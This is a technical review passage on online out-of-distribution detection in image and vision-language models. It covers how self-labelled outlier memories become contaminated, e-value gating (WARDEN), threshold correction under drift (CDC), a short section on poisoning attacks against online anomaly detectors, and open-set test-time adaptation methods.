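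TTL also made most of its improvement in the first 1,280 images. When Ye and colleagues stopped updating it at that point, FPR95 on ImageNet was 14.2%, compared with 12.5% when updates continued. At π = 0.17, 1,280 images include about 218 outliers. At π = 0.01, a detector would have to process nearly 22,000 images to receive as many. If its selection rule also picked 10% of ID inputs, it would have learned from about 2,150 wrong examples by then.

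## How wrong updates accumulate, and how to limit them

An online detector learns from its own pseudo-labels, so one mistake can lead to others. In the earlier two-store example, a leaf had a similarity of 0.7 to the ID store and 0.5 to the outlier store, for a score of −0.2. Suppose the detector stores a yellowed but healthy leaf as an outlier. The next yellowed leaf may then have a similarity of 0.9 to the outlier store, which raises its score to 0.2. The detector becomes more likely to store that leaf as an outlier too, which raises the scores of later yellowed leaves. The reverse can happen in a memory of ID examples, where a wrongly stored flower makes later flowers look normal.

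Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case while developing AdaODD, when they tried a score that compares an input's distances to outliers stored in a memory and to ID examples. With true outliers in the memory, the score's average AUROC was 99.77%. When the detector had to collect the outliers itself, AUROC fell to 1.82%. They attribute the drop to the initially empty memory and the ID inputs that later entered it. But an AUROC that close to zero means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed, so the score may also have had a systematic fault.

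Balachandran developed a mathematical model of this feedback in July 2026 and tested it on a wide range of data. The work is a single-author preprint, and the code is due to be released only once the paper is accepted. There is no sign yet of peer review or independent replication.

### How large the wrong share becomes

Suppose an outlier memory has n entries, of which m are really ID inputs. Its impurity is ρ = m/n. The detector then adds r entries, w of them wrong, so the new impurity is

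ρ_new = (m + w)/(n + r) = ρ + (r/(n + r)) · (w/r − ρ)

The impurity moves towards w/r, the wrong share among the new entries. With feedback, that share itself depends on ρ. Balachandran models its average as a + bρ, capped at 1. Here a is the wrong share when the memory is clean, and b measures how strongly existing errors produce new ones. The impurity stops changing on average when a + bρ = ρ, which gives the equilibrium

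ρ* = a/(1 − b)

If b is below 1 and the memory keeps growing, the impurity converges with probability 1 to the smaller of ρ* and 1. If b is 1 or more, the memory ends up entirely wrong for any a above zero.

When b is close to 1, small changes in a have large effects on the equilibrium. With b = 0.945, the equilibrium is 0.05/0.055, or about 0.91, for a = 0.05, but only about 0.55 for a = 0.03. A developer whose estimate of a is off by two percentage points could therefore expect a memory that is half wrong and get one that is almost useless, or the reverse.

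Balachandran pooled 4.3 million stored inputs and estimated a = 0.048 and b = 0.947, which again gives an equilibrium of 0.91. Contamination would be complete if a were at or above 1 − b. The preprint's text reports that this holds in every setting, but its table of pooled estimates shows it for only one of four groups of networks.

The pooled value of b is also a poor measure of feedback. Once a memory has settled, the proportion of its new entries that are wrong equals the proportion of its existing entries that are wrong. If some memories settle at 20% and others at 95%, the pooled data will lie near a line of slope 1 even if the existing entries have no influence on which new ones are stored. Balachandran acknowledges that the pooled slope reflects the test procedure, and also gives separate estimates for each outlier rate, which we used to derive the last column.

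| π | a (wrong share with a clean memory) | b (feedback) | Equilibrium impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

At π = 0.01, there is hardly any feedback. The memory fills with ID inputs because 94% of new entries are wrong from the start. At π = 0.1, feedback raises the share of wrong entries from 17% to 74%. At π = 0.5, feedback multiplies the initial error by ten, but the memory still consists mostly of outliers.

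### How much detection suffers

Balachandran ran the experiments on 96 combinations of network, ID data and outliers. The networks were image classifiers, general-purpose image models such as CLIP, text models and document models. The outlier rate was 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5, and outliers arrived at random or in bursts. All detectors used stored features and a nearest-neighbour base score, and Balachandran compared each detector with the same detector without updates.

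In bursty streams with π of at most 0.1, the outlier memory lowered AUROC by 0.163 on average, and more than 90% of its entries were ID inputs. A repeat on all 96 combinations with new random seeds gave a smaller average loss of 0.114. Balachandran attributes the difference to the seeds, but averages over so many runs should vary less, so the first figure may come from a smaller set of combinations. A memory of ID examples did much less harm, with average losses of 0.026 and 0.028, because the inputs that look most like ID data are seldom outliers when there are few outliers in the stream.

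The damage can be hard to notice. The detectors with contaminated outlier memories flagged almost nothing, so a developer who monitored only the number of flags might conclude there were few outliers.

Storing fewer inputs reduced the harm but did not prevent it. Balachandran tested 12 of the combinations in bursty streams with π = 0.01 or 0.05, varying the share of each batch that the detector had to store.

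| Share of each batch stored | AUROC loss, outlier memory | Runs harmed, outlier memory | AUROC loss, ID memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.082 | 61% | −0.001 |
| 10% | 0.151 | 79% | 0.002 |
| 20% | 0.286 | 92% | 0.010 |
| 30% | 0.307 | 92% | 0.014 |
| 50% | 0.367 | 99% | 0.019 |

These experiments provide good evidence that a forced storage rule can ruin an outlier memory, but less support for the "sharp threshold" in the preprint's title. No combination had a b above 1, the point at which the theory predicts complete contamination for any a. Balachandran instead defines the critical outlier rate as the lowest π at which the equilibrium impurity reaches one half, and reports that predictions matched observations on all 96 combinations. But impurity was highest at π = 0.01, the lowest rate tested, so any memory that failed there would have the same observed critical rate. The criterion for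 a match also allowed an error of about a factor of three.

### Why rare outliers in bursts are the hard case

Suppose a detector receives 100 batches of 64 photographs and stores the seven most outlier-like photographs from each. At π = 0.01, about 64 of the 6,400 photographs are flowers. Even if the flowers are spread evenly across batches and the detector ranks them all correctly, it stores 636 leaves along with the 64 flowers, so 91% of its memory is wrong.

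If all 64 flowers arrive in one batch, the detector stores only seven of them. The other 99 batches contain only leaves and add 693 entries, so 99% of the memory is wrong. If the memory holds 512 entries and discards the oldest first, it also loses all seven flowers about 73 batches after the burst. The detector will then compare the next burst of flowers with a memory full of unusual leaves.

A memory in which errors are common at first can also improve. *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026) studies classifiers that keep a memory of examples for each class. When every memory was initially filled with examples from the wrong classes, the share of correct entries rose from 0% to 66% with one network and 73% with another. In the model's terms, the equilibrium impurity was at most about a third. Such a classifier regularly receives new examples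 of its classes, whereas an outlier memory may receive no outliers for thousands of inputs.

### Storing inputs only on evidence from a clean reserve

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, allows the detector to store nothing and keeps the memory out of the decision about what to store. It works as follows:

1. Score each input with a frozen base detector and compute its conformal p-value, p, against a clean reserve.
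2. Convert this to an e-value, e = 0.1 · p^(−0.9).
3. In a batch of K inputs, find the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(δk), and store those k inputs. Balachandran uses δ = 0.1.

An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the input is ID. It is like the payout from a one-euro bet that the input is an outlier, at odds that give no profit on average if the input is ID. A large e-value is evidence of an outlier, because an ID input has at most a 10% chance of an e-value of 10 or more. The formula in step 2 converts p-values of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.001 to e-values of about 0.19, 6.3 and 50.

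The third step is the e-BH procedure, a counterpart to the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that Wang and Ramdas (2020) developed in *False discovery rate control with e-values*. It keeps the FDR at or below δ however the e-values depend on one another. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a short proof. If the procedure selects k inputs, each has an e-value of at least K/(δk). Each wrongly selected input adds 1/k to the share of selections that are wrong, and 1/k is at most δe/K, where e is that input's e-value. An ID input's e-value averages at most 1, so the wrong share averages at most δ times the ID inputs' share of the batch.

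Because of this generality, e-BH often selects too few inputs. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration*, published in 2024, notes that the actual FDR of e-BH is often far below the target, so it makes fewer detections than it could.

WARDEN will rarely store isolated outliers. With Balachandran's settings of K = 64 and a reserve of 1,500, the largest possible e-value is about 72. Storing k inputs requires each to have an e-value of at least 640/k, which is 80 for eight inputs and 71 for nine. WARDEN therefore stores either nothing or at least nine inputs from a batch, and it can store exactly nine only if all of them score above the entire reserve. A burst of flowers can contain that many outliers, but at π = 0.01 in random order the average batch contains 0.64, so the memory will stay almost empty.

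#### Why controlling the FDR in each batch is not enough

Limiting the average wrong share per batch does not limit the wrong share in the memory. Suppose 1,000 batches contain only leaves, and the detector stores one leaf from each of 100 batches and nothing from the rest. The wrong share is 100% in those 100 batches and counts as zero in the other 900, so the average is 10%, which meets a 10% limit. But the memory contains 100 leaves and no flowers, so its wrong share is 100%.

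The stronger guarantee comes from requiring every stored input to have an e-value of at least 10, even when WARDEN stores an entire batch. This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006 or less, which few ID inputs have. Balachandran proves that, for at least 95% of the reserves a developer might draw, the expected number of wrong entries is at most 0.62 per batch of 64. This bound holds for any outlier rate, order of arrival or existing contamination, because the memory does not affect the p-values.

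This removes the feedback, but the memory can still contain wrong entries. If the detector stores six true outliers per batch on average, the bound limits the long-run impurity to about 9%. If it stores only 0.6, the limit is about 51%. The measured impurity was much lower, at most 11.1% in the main experiments. In the repeat with new seeds, six runs exceeded that figure, all with fewer than ten entries in memory.

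The proof also requires the reserve to follow the same distribution as the current ID inputs. Balachandran ensured this by taking the reserve from held-out test data, but a deployed detector may have only older data ("When ordinary inputs change too" covers the consequences).

### The protected memory did not improve detection

WARDEN's AUROC never fell below the frozen baseline's, but only because WARDEN ranks inputs by the frozen base score. It uses the memory in a separate test, and flags an input if either the input's base score or its similarity to stored outliers is unusual enough. Each test gets half of the allowed 10% false-alarm rate.

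Balachandran ran WARDEN with and without the second test on 3,840 streams. The memory raised the detection rate by a median of 0.0 percentage points overall and 0.8 at π = 0.5. Giving the whole false-alarm allowance to the base score instead raised detection by a median of 11 percentage points over WARDEN. Part of that gain comes from a higher actual false-alarm rate, 9.9% compared with WARDEN's 5.7%. A developer would still have done better with the frozen detector in these tests, because WARDEN prevents harm from a memory that brings no benefit.

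One reason may be that the gate only stores outliers whose base scores are already extreme. These can help detect the outliers that the base score misses only if the two groups are similar. But Balachandran also found no gain without the gate. Adding thousands of true ID examples to the nearest-neighbour store changed AUROC by less than 0.005, and comparing inputs with a clean outlier memory made detection worse.

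### Why other researchers report large gains

These findings conflict with other results for the same kind of detector. On far outliers for CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 93.6% with OODD, compared with 82.4% for an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector. Zhang and colleagues reduced the miss rate on ImageNet from 54% to 16% with AdaODD.

**Balachandran tested simplified versions of both methods.** The "OODD-style" detector stores a fixed share of each batch, lets the memory influence what it stores and discards the oldest entries first. The original OODD uses a fixed ID score and a priority queue, so it avoids both the feedback and the loss of old outliers. In the flower example, it could store all 64 flowers from the burst and keep them. But Yang and colleagues found that detection got worse when they made the queue very large, because more ID inputs entered it.

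The "AdaODD-style" detector stores only ID examples, while the original also stores outliers. Zhang and colleagues expected extra ID examples to help little, since the store already contains the training data. The change of less than 0.005 is consistent with their view, so the disagreement is about stored outliers.

**The streams differ.** AdaODD's standard tests set the threshold on ID data and then gave the detector only outliers, so it could not store an ID input by mistake. Zhang and colleagues also tested a shuffled mixture on CIFAR-10, where the miss rates were almost the same. But judging by the usual sizes of these datasets, at least a third of the inputs in each mixture were outliers. None of these streams resembles one with 1% outliers arriving in bursts. This difference can explain why Balachandran's memories filled with ID inputs, but not why a clean memory failed to help.

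**The features differ.** Balachandran whitened all features, making them uncorrelated and equally variable in every direction. Distances between whitened features may already capture what a memory would add, and Balachandran claims that a memory brings no gain only for such features. Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues instead scaled each feature vector to length one. Such choices can matter a great deal. Without this scaling, AdaODD's FPR95 on ImageNet rose by 66 percentage points.

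The choice of base score seems less important. Adding OODD's outlier store on CIFAR-100 raised AUROC on far outliers by 11.2 percentage points for the nearest-neighbour score, 8.0 for energy and 6.9 for the largest logit. All three tests used features without whitening, so whitening remains a possible explanation. Testing this would require running the original OODD on the same streams with and without whitening.

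The outlier rate and stream order therefore probably explain most of the collapse, with the simplified storage rules making it worse. Whitening could plausibly explain why clean memories gave no gain, but the evidence for this is indirect. Both results may not hold for a developer using different features.

### Simpler safeguards

A stricter selection margin is easy to add to a detector that stores inputs above a threshold. Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off for AdaODD on ImageNet. The false-alarm rate in the table comes from rescoring the ID data after the updates.

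| Selection margin γ | False-alarm rate after updates | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.9% | 16.0% |
| 1.1 | 5.6% | 30.2% |
| 1.2 | 5.4% | 37.8% |
| No storage | 5.0% | 54.3% |

Raising γ from 1.0 to 1.2 removed most of the additional false alarms, but also more than half of the improvement in detection. Because these streams contained only outliers, the table shows the drawback of a stricter margin but not its main benefit, which is to keep ID inputs out of the memory.

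Another option is to reset the detector to its original state at regular intervals. *RDumb* (2023) proposed this for classifiers that adapt during testing. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that the best interval varies by case. In an outlier detector, a reset also deletes the outliers that were stored correctly.

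Resets help only if contamination builds up slowly. Suppose a clean memory grows to ten times its original size. With the estimates of a and b for π = 0.5, the model predicts an impurity of about 4%, so a reset could come well before impurity reaches its equilibrium of 20%. With the estimates for π = 0.01, impurity would already be about 87%. Frequent resets would then leave the detector with little useful memory.

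Using a frozen copy of the original detector to choose the entries, as in OODD, removes the feedback but doesn't solve the problem of forced storage. The frozen detector also can't learn to select outliers it originally missed.

A simple combination stores an input only if the frozen detector gives it a p-value of 0.006 or less against a clean reserve. This rule has the same bound of 0.62 wrong entries per batch as WARDEN, because that part of the proof doesn't depend on e-BH. It can also store a single outlier. But at π = 0.01, a batch of 64 would add on average about 0.4 wrong entries and at most 0.64 correct ones, so more than a third of the memory would be wrong. The e-BH step avoids this by requiring more evidence when few inputs look unusual.

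If a developer expects outliers to be rare, the frozen score with a minimum level of evidence seems a better starting point than resets. There is little reason to keep the resulting memory if it is nearly empty or does not improve detection.

### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker may also supply inputs to change the detector. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied a detector that treats inputs near a central point as normal and moves that point as new data arrive. An attacker can try to move this point gradually until the detector treats a harmful input as normal.

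Kloft and Laskov derived the best attack on this detector and calculated how far it could move the centre. The attack was effective without constraints, but suitable limits on the attacker's share of the traffic or on the false-alarm rate put a strict upper bound on the attacker's gain. An operator could limit the false-alarm rate, for example, by stopping the updates when the detector starts to reject too many known normal inputs.

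Attacks may be harder in practice than in some experiments. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su et al. argue that earlier work often gave attackers unrealistic advantages, such as access to other users' harmless inputs. Under more realistic conditions, they found that test-time adaptation methods were more robust than researchers had believed.

WARDEN's limit on wrong entries also holds against an attacker who knows the reserve and the code, provided the attacker can't alter the reserve or the ID inputs. Balachandran tested this by making outliers increasingly similar to ID examples. The memory stayed clean and false alarms did not increase, but the detection rate fell from 61.5% to 21.6% at the mildest level of the attack and to 0.4% at the strongest. The attack worked without corrupting the memory because the frozen detector no longer scored the altered outliers as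 unusual.

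## When ordinary inputs change too

Guarantees that rely on a clean reserve hold only if current ID inputs follow the same distribution as the reserve. In an orchard, a new camera or a wet summer could make ordinary leaves look different from the ones the developer set aside. The detector may then flag the new leaves as outliers, and the classifier may misdiagnose them.

### What drift does to a fixed threshold

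Balachandran set thresholds on training data for a false-alarm rate of 10% and measured an average of 19.4% on test data. The rate was between 1.3 and 2.2 times the target, depending on the group of networks. Thresholds set on held-out ID test inputs gave 10.0%. The variance of the features had changed, so correcting only their mean did not help. Correcting both closed about 75% of the gap using known ID test inputs, but only about 38% using estimates from the stream.

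Part of this gap may arise because the features fit the training images more closely than new ones, rather than from drift in the usual sense. Benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 take their training and test images from the same source, but Balachandran fitted the whitening step to training data, and some of the networks had trained on those images too. A developer can avoid this part of the problem by setting the threshold on ID inputs that were not used in training, but that does not protect against a later change in the leaves themselves.

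Drift also affects what a detector stores. Suppose the scores of ID inputs move from N(0, 1) to N(0.5, 1) while the reserve stays the same. About 2.2% of ID inputs then have p-values of 0.006 or less, which WARDEN requires for its outlier memory. In a batch of 64 leaves, an average of 1.4 would qualify, compared with 0.4 before the drift.

AdaDetect is more vulnerable to drift because it trains a classifier to find any difference between the unlabelled pool and older ID data. If the drift is easy to recognise, the classifier will score drifted leaves higher than the reserve leaves, which also predate the drift. The procedure may then flag nearly the whole batch.

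### Drift and outliers can produce identical data

Suppose 10% of training leaves score above a threshold. The detector then receives 1,000 photographs, and 145 of them exceed it. There are two possible explanations:

- **Drift.** All 1,000 photographs show leaves, and unusual-looking leaves have become more common.
- **Outliers.** There are 950 leaves that score as before, so 95 of them exceed the threshold. The other 50 photographs are outliers, whose scores follow the same distribution as those of the most unusual 10% of training leaves.

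With some kinds of drift, the share of inputs above every threshold, not just this one, is the same under both explanations. A method without labels must then behave the same way in both cases.

In the drift case, a false-alarm limit of 10% allows at most 100 flags. In the outlier case, the 95 leaves and 50 outliers above the threshold have the same distribution of scores, so flagging the top 100 catches only about 100/145, or 69%, of the outliers. A developer who knew that outliers had arrived could flag all 145 and catch every outlier, with a false-alarm rate of 95/950, which is still 10%.

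Balachandran proves the general result. Let S(t) be the share of training ID inputs that score above t, and let τ be the threshold at which S(τ) = α. In the outlier case, all outliers score above τ, and a share S(t)/α of them score above any higher threshold t. In both cases, the share of test inputs above t is

(1 − π)S(t) + πS(t)/α = (S(t)/α) · [π + α(1 − π)]

In the drift case, every input is ID, so this share is the false-alarm rate. Keeping it at or below α requires

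S(t)/α ≤ α/(π + α(1 − π))

The left-hand side is the detection rate in the outlier case, so the right-hand side is an upper bound on that rate. A threshold below τ does not avoid this bound, because it would make the false-alarm rate in the drift case at least π + α(1 − π), which is more than α.

| Outlier rate π | Ceiling on detection, α = 0.10 | Ceiling on detection, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
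| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The ceiling falls as π rises because what looks like a larger group of outliers could equally well be a larger drift in the ordinary inputs. The ceiling is exact for this pair of cases, since a developer with unlimited data can reach it by flagging the highest-scoring fraction α of the stream.

The theorem shows that no label-free method can both guarantee the false-alarm limit under every drift and detect more than this share of every kind of outlier. A more complicated decision rule would not help, because the observed data are the same in both cases. But the theorem does not limit detection in a particular application, where the outliers may score far above the tail of the ID inputs.

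An extra assumption can remove the ambiguity. If the developer knows that the ID inputs have not changed, the excess of high scores must come from outliers. The developer could also assume that drifted leaves rarely score as high as outliers, but cannot check this using the unlabelled scores.

Labels are a safer solution, and a few may be enough. In the example, 34% of the 145 high-scoring photographs are outliers in one case and none are in the other. If an expert inspects ten at random, the chance of finding no outliers in the first case is about 1.2%. A mixture of drift and outliers would require more labels.

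### Correcting the threshold without labels

Balachandran's correction, called CDC (certified decontaminated calibration), takes the threshold from recent test inputs without trying to identify the outliers among them. It works as follows:

1. Compute conformal p-values for the n most recent test inputs against the old reserve. Apply Storey's estimator with a cut-off of 0.5 and add an allowance for sampling error. Call the result π_up, which serves as an upper bound on the outlier rate.
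2. Set the threshold at the quantile 1 − α(1 − π_up) + ε_n of the recent scores, where ε_n = √(log(2/η)/(2n)) + 1/n and 1 − η is the confidence level.
3. Use this threshold for the next batch, then update the window of recent inputs.

Take 4,000 inputs, a false-alarm limit of 10% and 95% confidence. Storey's estimator might give 0.037, and the allowance is 0.043, so π_up is 0.08. With ε_n = 0.022, the quantile is

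1 − 0.10 × 0.92 + 0.022 = 0.930

The threshold is therefore near the 93rd percentile of the recent scores. Only 7% of the window exceeds it, and after allowing for sampling error, at most 9.2% of the test distribution does. In the worst case, all of these inputs are ID. Since at least 92% of the stream is ID, the false-alarm rate is then at most 0.092/0.92, or 10%. This bound holds however the outliers score and however the ID inputs have drifted, as long as π_up is at least as large as the true outlier rate.

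Balachandran tested CDC in 1,695 runs in which the old threshold had a false-alarm rate of at least 12% and π was at most 0.1. With CDC, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. The median run kept 67% of the detection rate of a threshold set with known ID test inputs, and a repeat with new random seeds gave 63%. The share fell as outliers became more common, from 81% at π = 0.01 to 75% at 0.05 and 54% at 0.10.

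These shares are close to the theoretical ceiling, but that doesn't show that CDC is nearly optimal. Balachandran acknowledges that the ceiling applies to outliers that score exactly like unusual ID inputs, and the outliers in the experiments were easier to detect. Some of the loss comes from the allowance for sampling error in π_up. Omitting it raised the share from 67% to 71%, with an average false-alarm rate of 4.5%.

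CDC also limits the total number of flags, however obvious the outliers are. Suppose π = 0.1, there is no drift, and every outlier scores above every leaf. With a window of 4,000, π_up averages 0.143 and CDC flags about 6.4% of the inputs, so in a steady stream it catches at most 64% of the outliers. At π = 0.5, it would catch at most about 5%. CDC is therefore suitable only when outliers are rare.

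#### The condition that needs labels

CDC's guarantee depends on π_up, and a developer can choose this bound in two ways. The developer can fix it in advance, for example by designing for at most 10% outliers. The false-alarm guarantee then holds whenever the true rate is below that limit. Or the developer can estimate it as in step 1, which Balachandran proves valid if

(1 − π)e ≥ πu

Here u is the share of outliers with p-values above 0.5, and e is 0.5 minus the share of current ID inputs with p-values above 0.5. Outliers that resemble ID inputs lower Storey's estimate, while an upward drift in ID scores raises it. The condition holds when the drift raises the estimate at least as much as these outliers lower it. If 48% of current ID inputs have p-values above 0.5, e is 0.02, and at π = 0.1 the condition holds only if u is at most 18%. Checking the condition would require knowing which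 inputs are outliers.

The condition matters less when outliers are rare. Even if π_up were 0, the same argument would limit the false-alarm rate to α/(1 − π), which is 10.5% at π = 0.05 and 11.1% at π = 0.10. The low rates in the experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether the condition held. They mainly support setting the threshold on current inputs. For rare outliers, a fixed bound seems preferable to an estimate, because it loses few detections and doesn't need the condition.

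CDC also needs a large window of independent inputs. With an estimate of 0.037, the quantile exceeds 1 when the window has fewer than about 300 inputs, so the detector flags nothing. Balachandran's 840 runs with bursts averaged a 4.1% false-alarm rate, but the guarantee does not cover them. With a window of 4,000, a proven correction for bursts of up to 100 inputs raises ε_n to about 0.4, so the detector would again flag nothing.

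### Adapting the classifier while outliers are present

If a classifier misdiagnoses leaves under unfamiliar light, moving the threshold does not correct its diagnoses. Open-set test-time adaptation updates the classifier during testing to diagnose these leaves correctly while still rejecting flowers. Bai, Canal and colleagues pursued the same two aims by retraining on a stored mixture.

Most tests use CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which contain CIFAR test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. Researchers mix these with images of house numbers that have the same corruptions, so a detector can't identify the outliers by image quality alone.

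#### Why lowering entropy on outliers harms both tasks

Lowering the entropy of a flower's prediction makes the flower look less like an outlier, as an earlier example showed, but it also changes weights that the classifier uses for leaves. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, found that outliers often produce gradients about ten times as large as those of ID inputs. At π = 0.1, outliers would then account for slightly more than half of the total gradient length, so a few flowers can influence an update as much as all the leaves.

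Even updates on ID inputs can weaken outlier detection. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, explain this through the length of the feature vector. Ignoring a constant, the logit for a class is

f_c(x) = ‖w_c‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θ_c

where z is the feature vector, w_c contains the output weights for class c, and θ_c is the angle between them. The output weights stay fixed during adaptation, so the network can raise its confidence either by turning z towards the right class or simply by making z longer. Zhao and colleagues found that feature vectors became longer for ID inputs and outliers alike.

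Suppose an ambiguous leaf has logits of 4 for scab, 3 for another disease and 0 for the remaining three classes. A flower has a logit of 2 for scab and 0 for the others. Their highest softmax probabilities are 0.70 and 0.65, so the flower looks slightly more like an outlier. If both feature vectors double in length, all the logits double and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.93. The predicted classes don't change, but the flower now looks less like an outlier than the leaf.

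Here are the accuracies on ID images and the AUROCs from Zhao and colleagues' experiments:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100-C accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100-C AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7 | 77.9 | 53.3 | 60.6 |
| New normalisation statistics only | 84.2 | 80.4 | 57.2 | 72.5 |
| Tent | 79.4 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 65.0 |
| OSTTA | 84.4 | 72.7 | 60.0 | 75.4 |
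| Tent with UniEnt | 84.3 | 92.3 | 59.1 | 89.3 |
| Tent with ROSETTA | 84.3 | 93.8 | 59.4 | 91.5 |

On CIFAR-10-C, Tent did worse than no adaptation on both tasks. On CIFAR-100-C, it did better than no adaptation, but recomputing the normalisation statistics without lowering entropy worked better on both measures.

#### From filtering outliers to learning from them

OSTTA (Lee et al., 2023) lowers entropy only on inputs it selects by confidence. This protected the classifier in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but AUROC on CIFAR-10-C was still lower than without adaptation.

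UniEnt, from Gao and colleagues in 2024, also learns from suspected outliers. It measures each input's distance to the nearest class prototype (a reference point for the class) and fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the distances. It then lowers entropy for the likely ID inputs and raises it for the likely outliers. In the table, this raises Tent's AUROC by 24 to 27 percentage points.

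But UniEnt also makes the classifier less certain about drifted ID inputs that it mistakes for outliers, and such mistakes are common. Zhao and colleagues tried every possible threshold on entropy, and even the best one sorted only 76% of images correctly on CIFAR-10-C and 67% on ImageNet-C.

Their own method, ROSETTA, replaces the entropy increase on suspected outliers with a loss that shrinks the feature vector, which lowers the logits. For suspected ID inputs, it adds a loss that turns the feature vector towards a running average for the predicted class, which can raise confidence without making the vector longer.

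The loss that shrinks the outliers' features improves detection more than the other added loss does, but it also lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, adding it raised AUROC from 85.6% to 93.8% and lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 84.3%. On CIFAR-100-C, AUROC rose by about six percentage points and accuracy fell by nearly two. ROSETTA therefore reduces the trade-off between detection and accuracy but does not remove it.

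#### Better separation, and its limits

Newer methods try to separate drifted ID inputs from outliers more accurately before updating the network. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents UAPA, which combines two scores. One measures how far an input is from every class according to a frozen copy of the original network. The other measures how little evidence the current network's logits provide for any class. UAPA then lowers or raises entropy as UniEnt does. It also pulls likely ID inputs towards class prototypes and pushes likely outliers away from them, updating the prototypes every ten batches.

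With Tent as the base method, UAPA reached an AUROC of 96.2% on CIFAR-10-C and 93.3% on CIFAR-100-C, with accuracies of 84.5% and 60.1%. Its lead over ROSETTA is uncertain because Hu and colleagues report an AUROC of 85.1% for ROSETTA on CIFAR-10-C, while ROSETTA's own paper reports 93.8%. The two papers nearly agree on UniEnt. The 85.1% figure is close to ROSETTA's result without the loss that shrinks outliers' features, so a different setting for that loss might explain the gap.

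Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation*, focus on the prototypes. In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class cluster tightly around a centre that points in the same direction as the class's output weights. Their method, ReNC, therefore uses the output weights as its initial prototypes and needs no training data. It splits inputs into two groups by their distance to the nearest prototype, lowers entropy only for the closer group, and gradually moves the prototypes towards the drifted inputs.

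Both methods can label inputs as outliers when there are none. Like TTL, ReNC always splits its inputs into two groups, even if all are leaves. UAPA rescales its evidence score within each batch, so the most uncertain leaf gets a value close to 1. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this score depends on the rest of the batch. The usual tests would not reveal the problem because they typically give every batch the same proportion of outliers, as *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (2026) points out ("Checking that an update helped" covers that paper's comparison).

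The large gains also depend on how much the outliers differ from the ID inputs. House numbers differ clearly from CIFAR images, even when both have the same corruptions. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-C, where the outliers were corrupted photographs from ImageNet-O, no method exceeded an AUROC of 61%. UAPA reached only 52.9% on Tiny-ImageNet-C with a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). When drifted ID inputs and outliers are this hard to tell apart, the pseudo-labels give little useful information for either task.

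### Noisy streams for vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP need no training on the task, so a developer can also choose not to adapt them. To test whether adaptation was worth the risk, Cao and colleagues compared frozen CLIP with adaptation methods on 44 pairs of ID data and outliers. Frozen CLIP did better than most of the methods, even though they filtered out suspected outliers before each update.

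To find the cause, they compared updates on different sets of images. The table shows Tent's results with CIFAR-10 as ID data, averaged over four outlier sets. An ID image counts as correct only if the detector accepts it and the classifier predicts the right class.

| Images used for updates | ID images correct (%) | Outliers detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen CLIP) | 82.6 | 91.1 |
| Only true ID images | 90.3 | 88.8 |
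| Images that the detector accepts | 88.7 | 70.2 |
| All images | 84.8 | 59.9 |

With perfect filtering, adaptation raised the classification score by nearly eight percentage points and lowered the detection score by only two. With realistic filtering, most of the classification gain remained, but the detection score fell by 21 points. These changes may be partly a threshold effect, because accepting more images raises the classification score and lowers the detection score.

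Cao and colleagues' solution, AdaND, keeps CLIP frozen so that outliers can't corrupt the classifier, and trains a separate outlier detector on CLIP's predictions. To stop the detector from flagging many ID images when the stream contains no outliers, AdaND adds Gaussian noise to the stream during training. On ImageNet, Cao and colleagues report improvements over existing methods of 8.32% in the harmonic mean of the two accuracies and 9.40% in FPR95. But the frozen classifier can't become more accurate by adapting to true ID images.

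*Dual Distribution Estimation for Zero-shot Noisy Test-Time Adaptation with VLMs* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of that gain without changing CLIP's weights. Its method, DDE, models the image features of each class with two normal distributions. One describes likely ID images that CLIP assigns to the class, and the other describes images for which CLIP ranks the class second. An image's score for a class rises if it fits the first distribution and falls if it fits the second. DDE adds these scores to CLIP's own, with a weight that starts low and grows as more images arrive. To detect outliers, it keeps the negative labels that match suspected outliers much better than they match likely ID images.

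Zhu and colleagues report a 3.70% improvement in the harmonic mean on ImageNet and a 6.20% reduction in FPR95. They argue that AdaND needs many images to train its detector and slows inference, whereas Cao and colleagues describe its computational demands as comparable to those of frozen CLIP. DDE avoids that training, but it chooses its likely ID images and suspected outliers by applying fixed thresholds to an unlabelled score. A drifted leaf that matches the negative labels well can therefore still be selected as a suspected outlier.

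## Checking that an update helped

Developers cannot tell from unlabelled data alone whether an update helped, because drift and outliers can look identical without labels (see "When ordinary inputs change too"). They therefore need labels, first for a trial before deployment and then for small audits while the detector is in use.

### A test protocol

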